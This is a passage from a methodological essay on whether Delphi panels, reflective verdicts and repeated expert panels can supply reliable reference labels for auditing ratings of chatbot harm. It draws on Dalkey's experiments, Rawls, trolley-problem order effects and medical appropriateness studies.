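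The older and newer rules for disagreement can give different results. In one of the manual's examples, eight of twelve panellists rate in the 1–3 band and four rate 7 or 8. Under the older rule, at least four ratings at each end count as disagreement, so the result is "uncertain". Under the newer rule, the distance of 3.5 is below the threshold of 3.78, so there is no disagreement and the median of 3 determines the verdict. On the harm scale that would be "harmless", even though a third of the panel put the answer in the harmful band. An auditor who chose the rule after seeing the ratings could therefore decide which raters counted as right.

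### What Dalkey found on questions with known answers

The best early evidence that Delphi improves judgements comes from questions with answers that researchers could check. In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues paid groups of UCLA students to estimate figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make informed guesses. Between rounds they saw the group's median and quartiles.

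In a comparison of 220 questions, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89, stayed the same on 80 and moved further away on 51. When it moved, it improved 64% of the time. The gain was small, but in each of the eleven groups at least as many questions got better as got worse. Dalkey and Brown, in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, later found the method at least as effective for short-range predictions.

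Answering a second time didn't help by itself. When one group answered 20 questions again without feedback, nine medians improved and nine got worse. In another group without feedback, four improved and seven got worse. Circulating the students' reasons along with the figures didn't improve accuracy any more than circulating the figures alone.

The comparison with meetings was less clear. Groups using questionnaires did better than groups in discussion on 13 of 20 questions, which could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions, saw the group's figures and answered again, and then talked the questions over in groups of two or three. Eight medians improved after the feedback and four got worse. After the discussion, nine improved and eight got worse. Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell in which Delphi forecasts of economic indices were more accurate than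 those from ordinary methods in 13 cases and less accurate in 2. *Group Judgment Technology*, a later research plan from a CCBS project that Dalkey led, describes the advantage over discussion in RAND's experiments as slight.

Dalkey tried to explain why the medians improved. He divided the students on each question into holdouts, who kept their first answer, and swingers, who changed it. The holdouts tended to start closer to the truth. When the swingers moved towards the group's average, they also moved towards the holdouts, which pulled the average towards the truth. This explains only part of the gain, and it depends on the holdouts being better informed than the swingers.

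That is plausible for a factual question, since someone who half-remembers the right figure has a reason to keep their answer. It is much less obvious for the letter to the mother. The panellist who stays at 8 may have seen a danger that the others missed, or may hold a strong view about families that no argument would change. If conviction makes people hold out, the swingers will move towards the most convinced panellists.

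### Agreement after feedback is weaker evidence than agreement before it

Over Delphi rounds, answers converged much more than they improved in accuracy. Dalkey (1968) reports in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that in most cases a wide spread of first answers narrowed with every round. In the 1968 experiments with UCLA students, how far students moved their answers depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the true answer.

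This made agreement a weaker sign of accuracy. In round one, the average error rose linearly with the spread of the answers, so closely grouped answers tended to be more accurate. In round two, the same spread went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that there was "too much convergence", because the spread had shrunk by more than the gain in accuracy justified.

To judge how secure a label is, an auditor should therefore look at the spread of the first-round ratings, which panelists gave before seeing the median. In the example, the first-round standard deviation of 2.0 describes the panel's doubt about the letter better than the later 1.3.

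Dalkey's experiments also included a small audit of students' confidence against known answers. In several sessions, the students rated their confidence or competence from 1 to 5. The correlation between a student's self-rating and their accuracy varied from 0.07 to 0.65 between groups, and the more confident students were never more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. But the average self-rating on a question tracked the group's error on it. When that average was 3 or more and the answers were close together, the median was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.15. When the average was similar but the answers were widely spread, the factor was about 2.6, though some of these categories contained few questions.

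The results suggest that asking a reference panel's members to state their own confidence in round one would be useful. The auditor can then use the average to identify less reliable labels, without assuming that the most confident panellist is right. Later work may offer more support for individual self-ratings, since CCBS lists using them to select more competent subgroups among the steps that improved accuracy much more than anonymous feedback had.

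### Dalkey and Rourke's test on values

Nobody can check a value judgement as Dalkey checked the number of telephones. He thought that Delphi might suit value judgements anyway, and his 1969 report proposed an indirect test. Executives who draw up a list of aims for their company, he argued, would not accept that any other list was just as good. They seem to assume that there is something to get right. If there is a "correct" judgement that a panel is trying to estimate, three things should follow:

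- Individual answers should not be capricious. Their distribution should have a reasonable shape, and should not be flat or piled up at both ends.
- Answers should converge when panellists see the group's feedback.
- Two similar groups should reach similar judgements, and should move in the same direction between rounds.

Dalkey and Rourke (1971) tested this in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*. Two groups of UCLA students listed and then rated the kinds of value they considered important to higher education and to the quality of life. The researchers examined the shape of the ratings, compared groups and rating methods, and compared how much the ratings changed between rounds with earlier results on factual questions.

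The ratings met all three expectations. Most distributions had a single peak and were roughly bell-shaped. Correlations between groups and between rating methods were high. The number of changes and the reduction in standard deviation were comparable to those for factual judgements. RAND's summary concludes that Delphi is suitable for "processing value material" as well as facts.

The conclusion is reasonable if "processing" means collecting and summarising. The students could do the task, and their answers had enough structure to make a median meaningful. The tests are worth repeating for any new panel, because an auditor should not use ratings of chatbot harm as labels if they have a flat distribution or change at random between similar panels. But an auditor treats a label as correct, and the inference to correctness is much weaker, because several things besides a correct answer would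 also produce these three results.

| Finding | Another possible cause |
|---|---|
| Ratings form a single peak | Panellists avoid the ends of the scale |
| Different groups give similar ratings | The groups share a background |
| Ratings converge after feedback | Panellists defer to the median |

The second row is a particular concern because both groups studied at the same university. Californian students in about 1970 probably shared many assumptions about what education is for, and some of those could have been mistaken. We can infer little from their agreement about how a group of parents, or of students in another country, would have rated the same values.

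Two panels' ratings can also correlate highly and still produce different verdicts if one panel is consistently harsher. If the milder panel gives a chatbot answer a median rating of 6 and the harsher panel gives it a 7, the milder panel's verdict is "uncertain" and the harsher panel's is "harmful".

### Could conformity produce the same convergence?

Convergence is weak evidence that panellists have learned from the feedback, because deference can also produce it. Suppose the nine panellists who read the letter to the mother learn nothing from the feedback, and each moves halfway towards the median out of deference. Their ratings then run from 3.5 to 6.5 instead of from 2 to 8, the standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and the formal disagreement disappears. If students guessing the number of telephones in Africa followed the same rule, their spread would also halve, so deference alone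 would produce equal convergence on facts and values.

On factual questions, such as the one about telephones, Dalkey could check the panel's answers against the truth. The median moved closer to it on 89 questions and further away on 51, so something other than deference was at work. Dalkey and Rourke had no such count for value judgements. They showed that answers moved about as much as on factual questions, but the evidence that Delphi improved factual judgements came from the direction of the movement rather than its size.

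RAND's summary acknowledges a further weakness in the comparison with factual questions. Performance on these varied greatly with the type of question, and earlier studies had not clearly identified a set that would make a fair comparison with value judgements. With such a wide range, many results could be called comparable.

Dalkey mentions one piece of evidence against pure deference in a footnote. People who state a personal value judgement, in effect "this is how I feel", reportedly converge very little after feedback. If people followed the median automatically, they would do so here too. They seem to change their answers mainly when they think a question has an answer that others may know better. This fits Dalkey's view that panellists treat some value questions as having correct answers. It doesn't show that those answers exist, because people also defer to others about things on which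 everyone is wrong.

The wording of the question may therefore affect how much a panel converges. Panellists have a reason to learn from each other if they are asked "How harmful would this letter be to a typical adult user?", but not if they are asked "How do you feel about this letter?" An auditor who found strong convergence with the first wording and little with the second would have learned how wording affects convergence, but nothing yet about the letter.

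Researchers could test for deference by randomly dividing panellists into three groups before round two. The first group would see only the median and quartiles, the second only the anonymous reasons, and the third nothing. If the first group changed their answers as much as the second, other people's numbers alone would be enough to change panellists' minds. Dalkey suggested a milder change, telling each panellist only their percentile in the round-one answers. Panellists with unusual answers would then know they were unusual but would have no exact figure to aim for.

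Rating broad values is also easier than judging a case. All nine panellists might rate both independence and family ties highly, as the students might have done, and still disagree about the letter because it puts the two in conflict. Stable ratings of general values don't guarantee stable verdicts on answers that force a choice between those values.

CCBS refers to an experiment in which people rated possible careers against a set of personal objectives. The group's ratings of the objectives predicted individual choices more reliably than the individuals' own ratings did. Unlike convergence, choices provide an outside check on the ratings, although they show what people want and not whether they are right to want it. The plan says that most of the desirable formal properties of group judgement carry over to values, but also that nobody had yet done careful experiments on which problems the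 procedures suit.

### Sackman's critique and Rowe and Wright's reply

RAND itself published the best-known attack on the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in principle, and probably in practice. He would have kept it only as an informal way to generate ideas. For anything else, he recommended rigorous questionnaires and experiments designed with social scientists trained in psychological measurement.

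Sackman argued that Delphi produces manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus. On this view, the narrowing spread of answers that organisers present as a success is a fault, for factual questions as well as for values. O'Brien (1978), in *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning*, examined the research on anonymity, expert respondents and pooled judgements, and found that the method's validity had still not been established after 25 years.

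Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of combining judgements. In 12 studies, Delphi groups did better than groups whose separate answers were simply averaged; they did worse in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, Delphi groups did better in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures.

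The review counters the charge that Delphi achieves nothing. If the rounds produced only empty suggestion, the final answers should not have beaten the plain averages so often, although a count of wins doesn't show how large the improvements were. The review doesn't refute all of Sackman's advice, since another well-designed procedure might do just as well. Even if Delphi improves forecasts, the review doesn't settle whether it improves value judgements such as verdicts on harm, because comparisons of accuracy need questions with a known answer or a later outcome.

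### Delphi as approximate ground truth

Researchers nevertheless use Delphi panels in place of an answer key. In 2026, one team used the result of a three-round Delphi as approximate ground truth for how readable pieces of computer code are. As with harm, experienced people disagree about readability, and no reference work lists the correct scores.

The word "approximate" is easier to justify for code. Researchers can time programmers as they read code and ask them what it does. If a panel rates the code as clear but most programmers misread it, the panel was probably wrong. Some chatbot answers can be checked in a similar way, such as when a panel approves advice about a medicine and patients who follow it fall ill. Researchers could also ask the user who sent the letter whether they regretted it, but panellists who put independence first and those who put family ties first might still disagree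 about whether the chatbot should have written it.

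## Can a judgement reached after reflection serve as the correct answer?

When no outcome can settle a question, as with the letter to the mother, an auditor can ask people for their judgement after they have considered it carefully. That judgement is a good reference label only if considered opinions deserve more trust than first ones.

The auditor should check stability and agreement separately. Stability means that a person who has reflected gives the same verdict when asked again, and agreement means that different people who have all reflected give the same verdict. As with Delphi panels, a group can be stable without agreeing. It can also look stable when its members aren't. If ten panellists split five to five on Monday and all ten have switched sides by Friday, the split is still five to five.

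### How to collect reflective verdicts

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Each panellist reads the user's question and the chatbot's answer, then records a verdict, a confidence rating and a sentence of reasons.
2. The organiser waits several days, so that the panellist is less likely to repeat the first rating from memory.
3. The panellist receives any missing facts, the best case for "harmful" and the best case for "harmless". Someone who believes each case writes it, and the organiser randomises which comes first.
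4. The panellist gives a second verdict and confidence rating.
5. The panellist records what changed and why. The reason might be a new fact, an oversight, a different standard of harm, or nothing they can name.

Everyone should read both cases, whatever their first verdict, to avoid the one-sided push that Cecil and Freedman's questionnaire may have given its adjudicators.

The reasons recorded in step 5 affect how the auditor can use the label. Suppose a chatbot gives someone a plan for a three-day fast, and a panellist switches from "harmless" to "harmful" on learning that the user takes insulin. If the raters never saw that fact, an auditor who uses the new label will count a reasonable judgement of "harmless" as an error. The auditor can either give the raters the fact or deliberately withhold it to test whether they are less confident when important information is missing.

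The reflective verdicts should come from panellists, not from the raters themselves. If raters supplied their own, a rater who changed nothing would count as right every time. Suppose the rater in the first section's example, who gave 60 high-confidence and 40 low-confidence ratings, reconsiders all 100 and changes 3 of the high-confidence ratings and 14 of the low-confidence ones. The rater's AUROC2 is 0.76 when scored against these second verdicts, compared with 0.64 against the panel. The higher figure shows only how well the rater's confidence predicted their own changes of mind.

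### Rawls on whose judgements count

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the American philosopher John Rawls (1951) asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between people's competing interests. He set out conditions for trustworthy moral judgements, starting with the people who make them. A competent judge, in his account, has at least normal intelligence, knows the facts of the case, looks for reasons on both sides, allows for their own prejudices, and can imagine what each interest means to the person who has it.

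Rawls deliberately left the judge's opinions out of this definition. He wanted to support moral principles by showing that competent judges' decisions fit them, and this would be circular if judges counted as competent only when they accepted those principles. An audit would be circular in the same way if the auditor screened panellists with a test on harm and admitted only those who gave the auditor's own answers.

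Even a competent judge can decide badly when frightened or rushed, so Rawls also set conditions for a "considered" judgement. Most of these conditions are easy to turn into instructions for a panel.

| Rawls's condition | Equivalent for a panel on AI answers |
|---|---|
| The judge neither suffers nor gains from the verdict | Pay and future work don't depend on verdicts |
| The case involves a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one | Answers come from real conversations |
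| The judge has studied the facts, and everyone concerned could state their side | Panellists get the missing facts and both cases |
| The judge feels certain | The second confidence rating is high |
| Competent judges give the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places | Panellists give the same verdict again, and others agree |
| The judge doesn't consciously apply ethical principles | Panellists judge without a written harm policy |

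Rawls included the last condition because he planned to test principles against the judgements. An auditor who isn't testing principles can drop it, but if the panel applies a company's written policy, its judgements mostly show what that policy implies.

The requirement that judges feel certain causes a problem for a confidence audit. If panellists and raters find the same answers difficult, keeping only the answers panellists feel sure about will remove many of those raters feel unsure about, leaving little variation in confidence to study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* also attributes to Joseph Raz the philosophical objection that hesitation makes a judgement more likely to be given up during reflection, but gives no reason to exclude it before reflection starts.

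The stability condition removes hard cases too. Rawls imagined a third of competent judges deciding one way, a third the other way, and a third unable to say. None of those judgements would count as considered, because he thought it unreasonable to trust a judgement that competent people dispute. This suited his purpose of collecting the clearer cases, finding principles that reproduce those judgements, and applying the principles to harder cases. A reference panel that only collects verdicts leaves the harder cases unlabelled, and these are often the ones an auditor most needs labelled.

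### Reflective equilibrium and ideal observers

Rawls also allowed principles to correct judgements. He noted that people often blame someone for a trait the person couldn't have chosen not to have. When they are reminded of the principle that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they frequently withdraw the blame.

Rawls later developed this two-way correction into the method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts principles and judgements to fit each other until the two agree. In narrow reflective equilibrium, the person only removes inconsistencies from their initial views. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics. He doubted that anyone could ever finish the task.

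For example, a panellist might call the letter to the mother harmless because adults are entitled to run their own lives. The organiser could then show them a chatbot answer that helps a man give his savings to a spiritual group. If the panellist calls this answer harmful, they have to limit the principle, change one of the verdicts, or explain why the cases differ. The five-step procedure never requires this choice because it treats each answer separately. An organiser could add a step in which panellists review pairs of their own verdicts that seem to conflict.

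Ideal-observer theories replace the actual judge with an imaginary one. The philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known modern version. According to a summary by the Swiss university EPFL, his ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine everything vividly, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise normal. Moral facts are excluded because the theory would be circular if the observer needed to know what was right in order to decide it. Rawls left the judge's opinions out of his definition of competence for the same reason.

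### Evidence of a fact, or part of what makes an answer good?

The claim that a reflective verdict is correct has two readings. On the evidence reading, reflection helps people discover something that is true whatever they conclude. Suppose a chatbot tells a runner with a swollen ankle to keep training. Whether this makes the injury worse depends on the ankle, and reflection helps only by getting panellists to notice and weigh the medical evidence. A unanimous panel that has thought hard can still be wrong, and a study of injured runners could show that it is.

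On the endorsement reading, an answer is good partly because people would endorse it on reflection. Ideal-observer theories work similarly, in that the observer's approval makes an action right rather than detecting that it already was. This reading is more plausible for the letter to the mother, because it is hard to see how later observation could show that independence matters more than family ties.

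Even if the right answer is whatever people would endorse after reflection, a real panel can get it wrong. Panellists aren't omniscient and may spend ten minutes on an item, so their verdict is only an estimate of what fuller reflection would produce. Defining the right answer this way also makes choices about procedure more important, because the organiser who selects the arguments is helping to decide what is right. The auditor has to say whose endorsement counts, since a panel may approve of a letter that the user comes to regret.

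The readings differ most when two careful people disagree. At least one of them is wrong if the disagreement is about the ankle, but both verdicts may be justified if it is about the letter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon accepts that two conflicting equilibria can be equally justified. He calls this pluralism and doesn't think it threatens objectivity. But an auditor who needs one label per answer can't use both verdicts.

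Many verdicts of harm combine a factual question with a value judgement. Panellists can predict what would probably happen to the user and then judge separately whether that risk is acceptable. If they agree on the prediction but disagree on whether the risk is acceptable, more medical evidence is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

Richard Brandt, another critic discussed in the encyclopedia, saw no reason to think that a person's initial moral beliefs are credible, however firmly held. A person could reach equilibrium and still have only a coherent fiction. Defenders reply that someone who has weighed many principles and arguments typically has a more credible view than someone who hasn't. At least on the evidence reading, this reply is partly an empirical claim.

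### What happens when people judge the same thing again

People sometimes change their labels for no reason, so an auditor shouldn't credit reflection with every change. Researchers can measure this noise by having the same annotator label the same items twice, with nothing new to read in between. Suppose a panellist changes 12 of 100 verdicts this way, and 20 of another 100 after reading the arguments. The arguments probably account for about 8 of those 20 changes. If the panellist slips at random on a share *e* of items each time, the two sets of labels in the repeat test will differ on a share 2*e*(1 − *e*), so 12% disagreement implies a slip rate of about 6%.

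High consistency doesn't prove that labels are correct, because people may remember their first label or make the same misreading each time. A panellist who thinks "harmful" means "illegal" could repeat all their original labels. Answering again also doesn't necessarily bring people closer to the truth, as Dalkey found when students repeated their estimates without feedback.

Deliberative polls, devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, test something closer to a full reflective verdict. A random sample of citizens fills in a questionnaire on a policy, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in moderated small groups, questions experts from opposing sides, and fills in the questionnaire again. Opinions often shift, which suggests that first answers are a poor guide to what people would think with more information.

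Shifts in opinion after deliberation don't show that the later opinions are more correct, since a policy question rarely has a known correct answer. The format also changes several things at once, so a participant may have shifted because they learned a fact or because they adjusted to the people at their table. To produce a reference label, the organiser should therefore collect second verdicts in writing after panellists receive new material but before any discussion, and compare them with the second verdicts of panellists who waited equally long and received no new material.

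Reflection has a reasonable record on questions with known answers. *What good is reflective reasoning?*, a summary of the research, concludes that it often improves judgements and decisions, though not always. Philosophers, who are trained to reflect, do unusually well on short mathematics problems that have an intuitive but wrong answer. Their judgements about moral cases give less reason to trust reflection.

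### Order effects in philosophers' judgements

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. One possible explanation was that the philosophers had answered too quickly. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

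The study used three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In Switch, a person diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In Push, the person shoves a hiker into its path, and in Drop, the person pulls a lever that drops someone into its path. Each participant read Switch and one of the other two in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

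| Scenario | Mean rating when read first | Mean rating when read second |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

An auditor who turned these averages into labels, with 4 as the dividing line, would label diverting the boxcar "good" or "bad" depending on which scenario people had read first. The auditor would label Push "bad" in either order. Order is therefore most likely to change a label when the average is near the dividing line.

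The researchers asked half the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds instead of 49 on the first scenario. Reflection also changed some answers. Those told to reflect gave the two scenarios the same rating 39% of the time, compared with 54% in the other group. But the order effects didn't shrink measurably, for philosophers or for anyone else, even though the study was large enough to detect quite small differences.

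Wording had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would save some disaster victims for certain and a gamble that might save all of them or none. When the options described how many people would die, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when the same options described how many would be saved. Reflection didn't reduce this difference either. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the findings on order.

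Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that a person who knows about order and framing effects can correct for them, but the experiment gives this little support. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects were no less susceptible to them, and those who said they already had a stable opinion on the trolley problem showed order effects at least as large as other philosophers'. These groups were small, so the study could have missed moderate differences, and it relied on philosophers' own reports of their expertise and stability. Still, an auditor would hope to get these two qualities from a long period of reflection.

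In five studies with over 1,800 participants, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021, *On Second Thought*) tried to make people reflect by using enforced delays, payment, a request for reasons, and a task meant to encourage analytic thinking. None of these changed people's judgements of well-known thought experiments about knowledge and about what names refer to. These weren't moral cases, so the results are only indirect evidence about verdicts of harm.

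Both teams tested what Kneer and colleagues call a thin form of reflection, which means giving a case more attention and effort. Neither supplied missing facts or a well-argued opposing case, so the five-step procedure might do better. The experiments are good evidence that a pause and an instruction to think carefully are not enough. An auditor should at least randomise the order of the answers and test whether it affects the final verdicts.

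### Different routes can end in different places

Even people who reflect without bias might reach different views. For example, two panellists might both start from the principle that a chatbot should help adults do what they choose, and both feel uneasy about the plan for a three-day fast. One decides that the principle needs an exception for health risks, while the other keeps the principle and dismisses the unease. When they then read an answer that helps someone plan a dangerous solo climb, the first calls it harmful and the second calls it harmless, though neither has broken any rule of the method.

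Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated groups of ten agents to explore how often this might happen. Each agent sorted cases with a rule made up of a typical case and a limit on how far other cases could differ from it. Some cases came with an intuition. When an intuition clashed with the rule, the agent could ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the typical case or change the limit. The agents never influenced each other, and the simulation guaranteed that each would reach its own equilibrium.

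When the ten agents started with different rules, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. They often diverged even when they all started with the same rule, and diverged more as more of the cases came with intuitions. They converged well only when they also shared several other things, including the order of the cases and the way they handled clashes. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are unlikely to share so much.

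Every agent resolved its own conflicts, so the results are a warning about agreement between agents rather than the stability of each agent's judgements. They probably overstate the problem for an audit, because agents counted as sharing an equilibrium only if they had the same rule and had sorted all the cases identically. Two panellists can hold different principles and still agree that a chatbot shouldn't tell someone on insulin to fast for three days.

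### Keeping only the verdicts that hold across several routes

An audit therefore doesn't need a shared moral outlook, provided it uses only the answers that get the same verdict by different routes of reflection. The organiser might set up four routes by varying which argument panellists read first and whether they see a milder or a more serious answer beforehand. Each panellist should take only one route per answer, because someone who has already read the arguments can't come to them fresh on a second route. With three panellists on each route, the majority decides that route's verdict, and the organiser keeps the answer if all four verdicts match.

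This rule loses a lot of items. The table shows 100 invented answers and assumes that the routes' verdicts are independent.

| Type of answer | Number | Chance that a route gives the likelier verdict | Expected number kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 60 | 95% | 49 |
| Debatable | 25 | 80% | 10 |
| Evenly balanced | 15 | 50% | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | 61 |

The organiser loses 39 answers, including 11 of the clear ones, and still keeps about 2 whose labels are no better than a coin toss. Requiring eight routes to match would remove nearly all the evenly balanced answers but leave only about 44 answers. Accepting seven matching routes out of eight would keep about 70, including one evenly balanced answer. Using eight routes also requires twice as many panellists as using four.

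Losing 39 of the 100 answers also affects the confidence scores. Raters probably make most of their errors on debatable answers, so a rater with 30 errors in the full set might have only 8 in the remaining 61. Changing one error from low to high confidence lowers AUROC2 by less than 0.02 when there are 30 errors, but by about 0.06 when there are 8. The smaller audit also can't show whether raters become less sure on contested answers, because it excludes most of them.

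Under the evidence reading, a label can be wrong even when every route leads to it. If all the briefing sheets for the swollen ankle omit the same medical finding, panellists on every route may wrongly agree that the runner can keep training. A physiotherapist's data on reinjury would test that answer better than four more routes.

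## Would another panel reach the same verdict?

An auditor usually convenes one panel and counts raters as right when they agree with its labels. A different panel with the same qualifications would probably have chosen some different labels. The best evidence on how many would differ comes from medicine, where researchers have asked several panels to judge the same cases.

"Stable" can mean three things here:

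- Stability between rounds means that the same panellists reach the same verdict before and after feedback or discussion.
- Stability over time means that the same panellists reach the same verdict when they rate the item again at a later date.
- Stability across panels means that a fresh panel, chosen by the same procedure, reaches the same verdict.

A confidence audit mainly needs stability across panels, because a rater's score shouldn't depend on which experts happened to serve on the panel. Stability between rounds is much easier to report, since every Delphi study already produces the figures.

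### How steady is a single panel?

*Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* (McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues, 1996) reports how a Dutch panel of cardiologists and heart surgeons rated the appropriateness of bypass surgery and angioplasty (widening a narrowed artery with a balloon) for 1,126 patient descriptions in a two-round modified Delphi. Most ratings stayed the same between rounds, agreement rose, and a significant number of verdicts moved from equivocal to definite. Individual panellists were slightly inconsistent, but the panel as a whole was very consistent.

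Inconsistency in such ratings often means that two related verdicts conflict. In an example from Fitch and colleagues, a panel approves a heart procedure for a patient with a negative stress test but rejects it for an otherwise identical patient with a positive one. Organisers of a Spanish panel found 90 potential inconsistencies of this kind among about 2,000 descriptions. Most were borderline cases in which one or two panellists could have changed the verdict by shifting their ratings slightly, so replacing two panellists could have changed many of these verdicts. The panel met again and unanimously changed some of them, almost always towards "appropriate".

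Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reviewed 37 studies of the RAND/UCLA method in *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*. They reported kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 for stability over time and 0.52 to 0.83 for agreement between separate panels. Only the first range includes hip and knee replacements, and only the second includes hysterectomies (removal of the womb), so their overlap doesn't show that replacing the whole panel makes little difference.

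### Why a steady panel can be hard to repeat

If exactly half of all qualified panellists would call the letter to the mother harmful, a panel of nine might vote 5 to 4 for "harmful", with nobody changing their mind in round two. That panel would be stable between rounds, but a fresh panel would have only a 50% chance of reaching the same verdict.

The table shows how often two panels would agree if each panellist voted independently and the majority decided.

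| Share of the pool who would vote "harmful" | Two panels of three agree | Two panels of nine agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 61% |
| 70% | 66% | 82% |
| 80% | 81% | 96% |
| 90% | 95% | over 99% |

Larger panels are more likely to agree with each other when the pool of experts leans clearly one way, but size doesn't help when the pool is evenly split. Discussion can undo some of the benefit of size. If one persuasive member of a nine-person panel wins over four others, the nine votes represent far fewer independent opinions.

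Feedback between rounds has a similar effect. Suppose three panels start with median ratings of 4, 5 and 7, and every panellist then moves towards their own panel's median. Agreement rises within each panel, but the medians stay just as far apart. So the rise in agreement on the Dutch panel is weak evidence of what a second Dutch panel would have decided.

Researchers in Rotterdam tried to predict the verdicts of future panels from one panel's ratings. Their software advised urologists on treating an enlarged prostate, using a statistical model of how the panel's verdicts depended on features such as age and symptoms. For one type of patient, Fitch and colleagues report a 96% probability that the panel would again find surgery appropriate if the rating process were repeated, and they extend this to "subsequent panels". The model can smooth out slips on individual cases because it is based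 on the panel's verdicts on similar ones. But it includes no data from people outside the panel, so if these panellists were unusually keen on surgery, the 96% reflects that preference.

### Three panels for each operation

Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998), in *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse*, directly tested whether different panels gave the same ratings. Medical specialty societies nominated experts, and the researchers used stratified random sampling to form three panels of nine for heart procedures (bypass surgery and angioplasty) and three for hysterectomy. Each panel separately rated the same patient descriptions on the RAND/UCLA method's nine-point scale.

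According to *Appropriateness criteria* (Shekelle, 2008), each heart panel had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who perform angioplasty, one cardiologist who doesn't, and two primary care doctors. The panels read the same publications but had separate moderators. Differences between their verdicts therefore came from the particular people, the moderators and the course of each discussion, not from the mix of specialties.

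The researchers asked whether each panel classed a procedure as inappropriate, a rating that reveals overuse. For the heart procedures, they also asked whether each panel classed a procedure as necessary, meaning that it would be wrong not to offer it.

| Verdict compared | Agreement between each pair of panels | Three-way kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Heart procedure is inappropriate or not | 95%, 94%, 96% | 0.52 |
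| Heart procedure is necessary or not | 93%, 92%, 92% | 0.83 |
| Hysterectomy is inappropriate or not | 88%, 70%, 74% | 0.51 |

The top row shows high agreement but a modest kappa, which tends to happen when one label is rare. If both statistics cover the same descriptions, each panel called about 55 in every 1,000 inappropriate, and any two panels agreed on only about 30 of those. Another panel then had a 55% chance of repeating a verdict of "inappropriate", compared with 97% for "not inappropriate". In an audit where harmful answers are equally rare, the "harmful" labels could be just as unreliable, and those labels determine whether a rater who flags an answer counts as right.

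Shekelle defends the method by comparing it with tests that cardiologists use every day. The kappa for reading coronary angiograms, X-ray images of the heart's arteries, is about 0.53. The comparison is fair for medical practice, where a doctor can weigh a doubtful test result against everything else known about the patient. A confidence audit has less protection against a doubtful label, because it treats the panel's label as the correct answer.

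The hysterectomy results also show that a single repeat can mislead. The two pairs of panels with low agreement, 70% and 74%, had one panel in common. An auditor who ran only the other two panels would have found 88% agreement and missed the lower figures.

Fitch and colleagues call the panels' reliability "less than adequate" for hysterectomy but good for the appropriateness of heart procedures. They conjecture that panels are most reliable when they can extrapolate from solid scientific evidence and when the outcomes are relatively objective. If so, verdicts on a chatbot's advice about drug doses should be easier to repeat than those on the letter to the mother. However, the two kappas for overuse were almost identical (0.52 and 0.51), so the contrast between the operations rests on percent agreement, which was higher for the heart procedures partly because panels rarely judged them inappropriate.

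### What "100 percent variation" means

Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's verdicts to real patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases classed as inappropriate showed a "100 percent variation" depending on the panel, and the proportion classed as necessary varied by 20 percent.

The first figure makes sense only as a relative difference. The proportion of operations judged inappropriate was about twice as high for the strictest panel as for the most lenient one. If the most lenient panel judged 4% inappropriate, for example, the strictest judged 8%. The figure doesn't mean that one panel judged every operation inappropriate and another judged none.

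When a category is rare, a large relative difference can involve few changed verdicts. An increase from 4% to 8% of patients is a 100% relative difference but adds 40 cases per 1,000, while an increase from 50% to 60% is a 20% relative difference and adds 100. An auditor who compares two panels should therefore report the number of labels that changed in each direction as well as the relative difference.

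### Cataract surgery and panels by post

*Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared panels that differed in specialty mix and way of working, as well as in their members. One consisted only of ophthalmologists, one included several specialties and met in person, and one included several specialties but worked by post. All three rated 2,894 patient descriptions, which the researchers then matched to 1,020 real operations.

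| Panel | Operations appropriate | Operations uncertain | Operations inappropriate | Descriptions inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists only | 92% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Mixed, in person | 92% | 7% | 1.9% | 6.6% |
| Mixed, by post | 70% | 26% | 3.5% | 7.3% |

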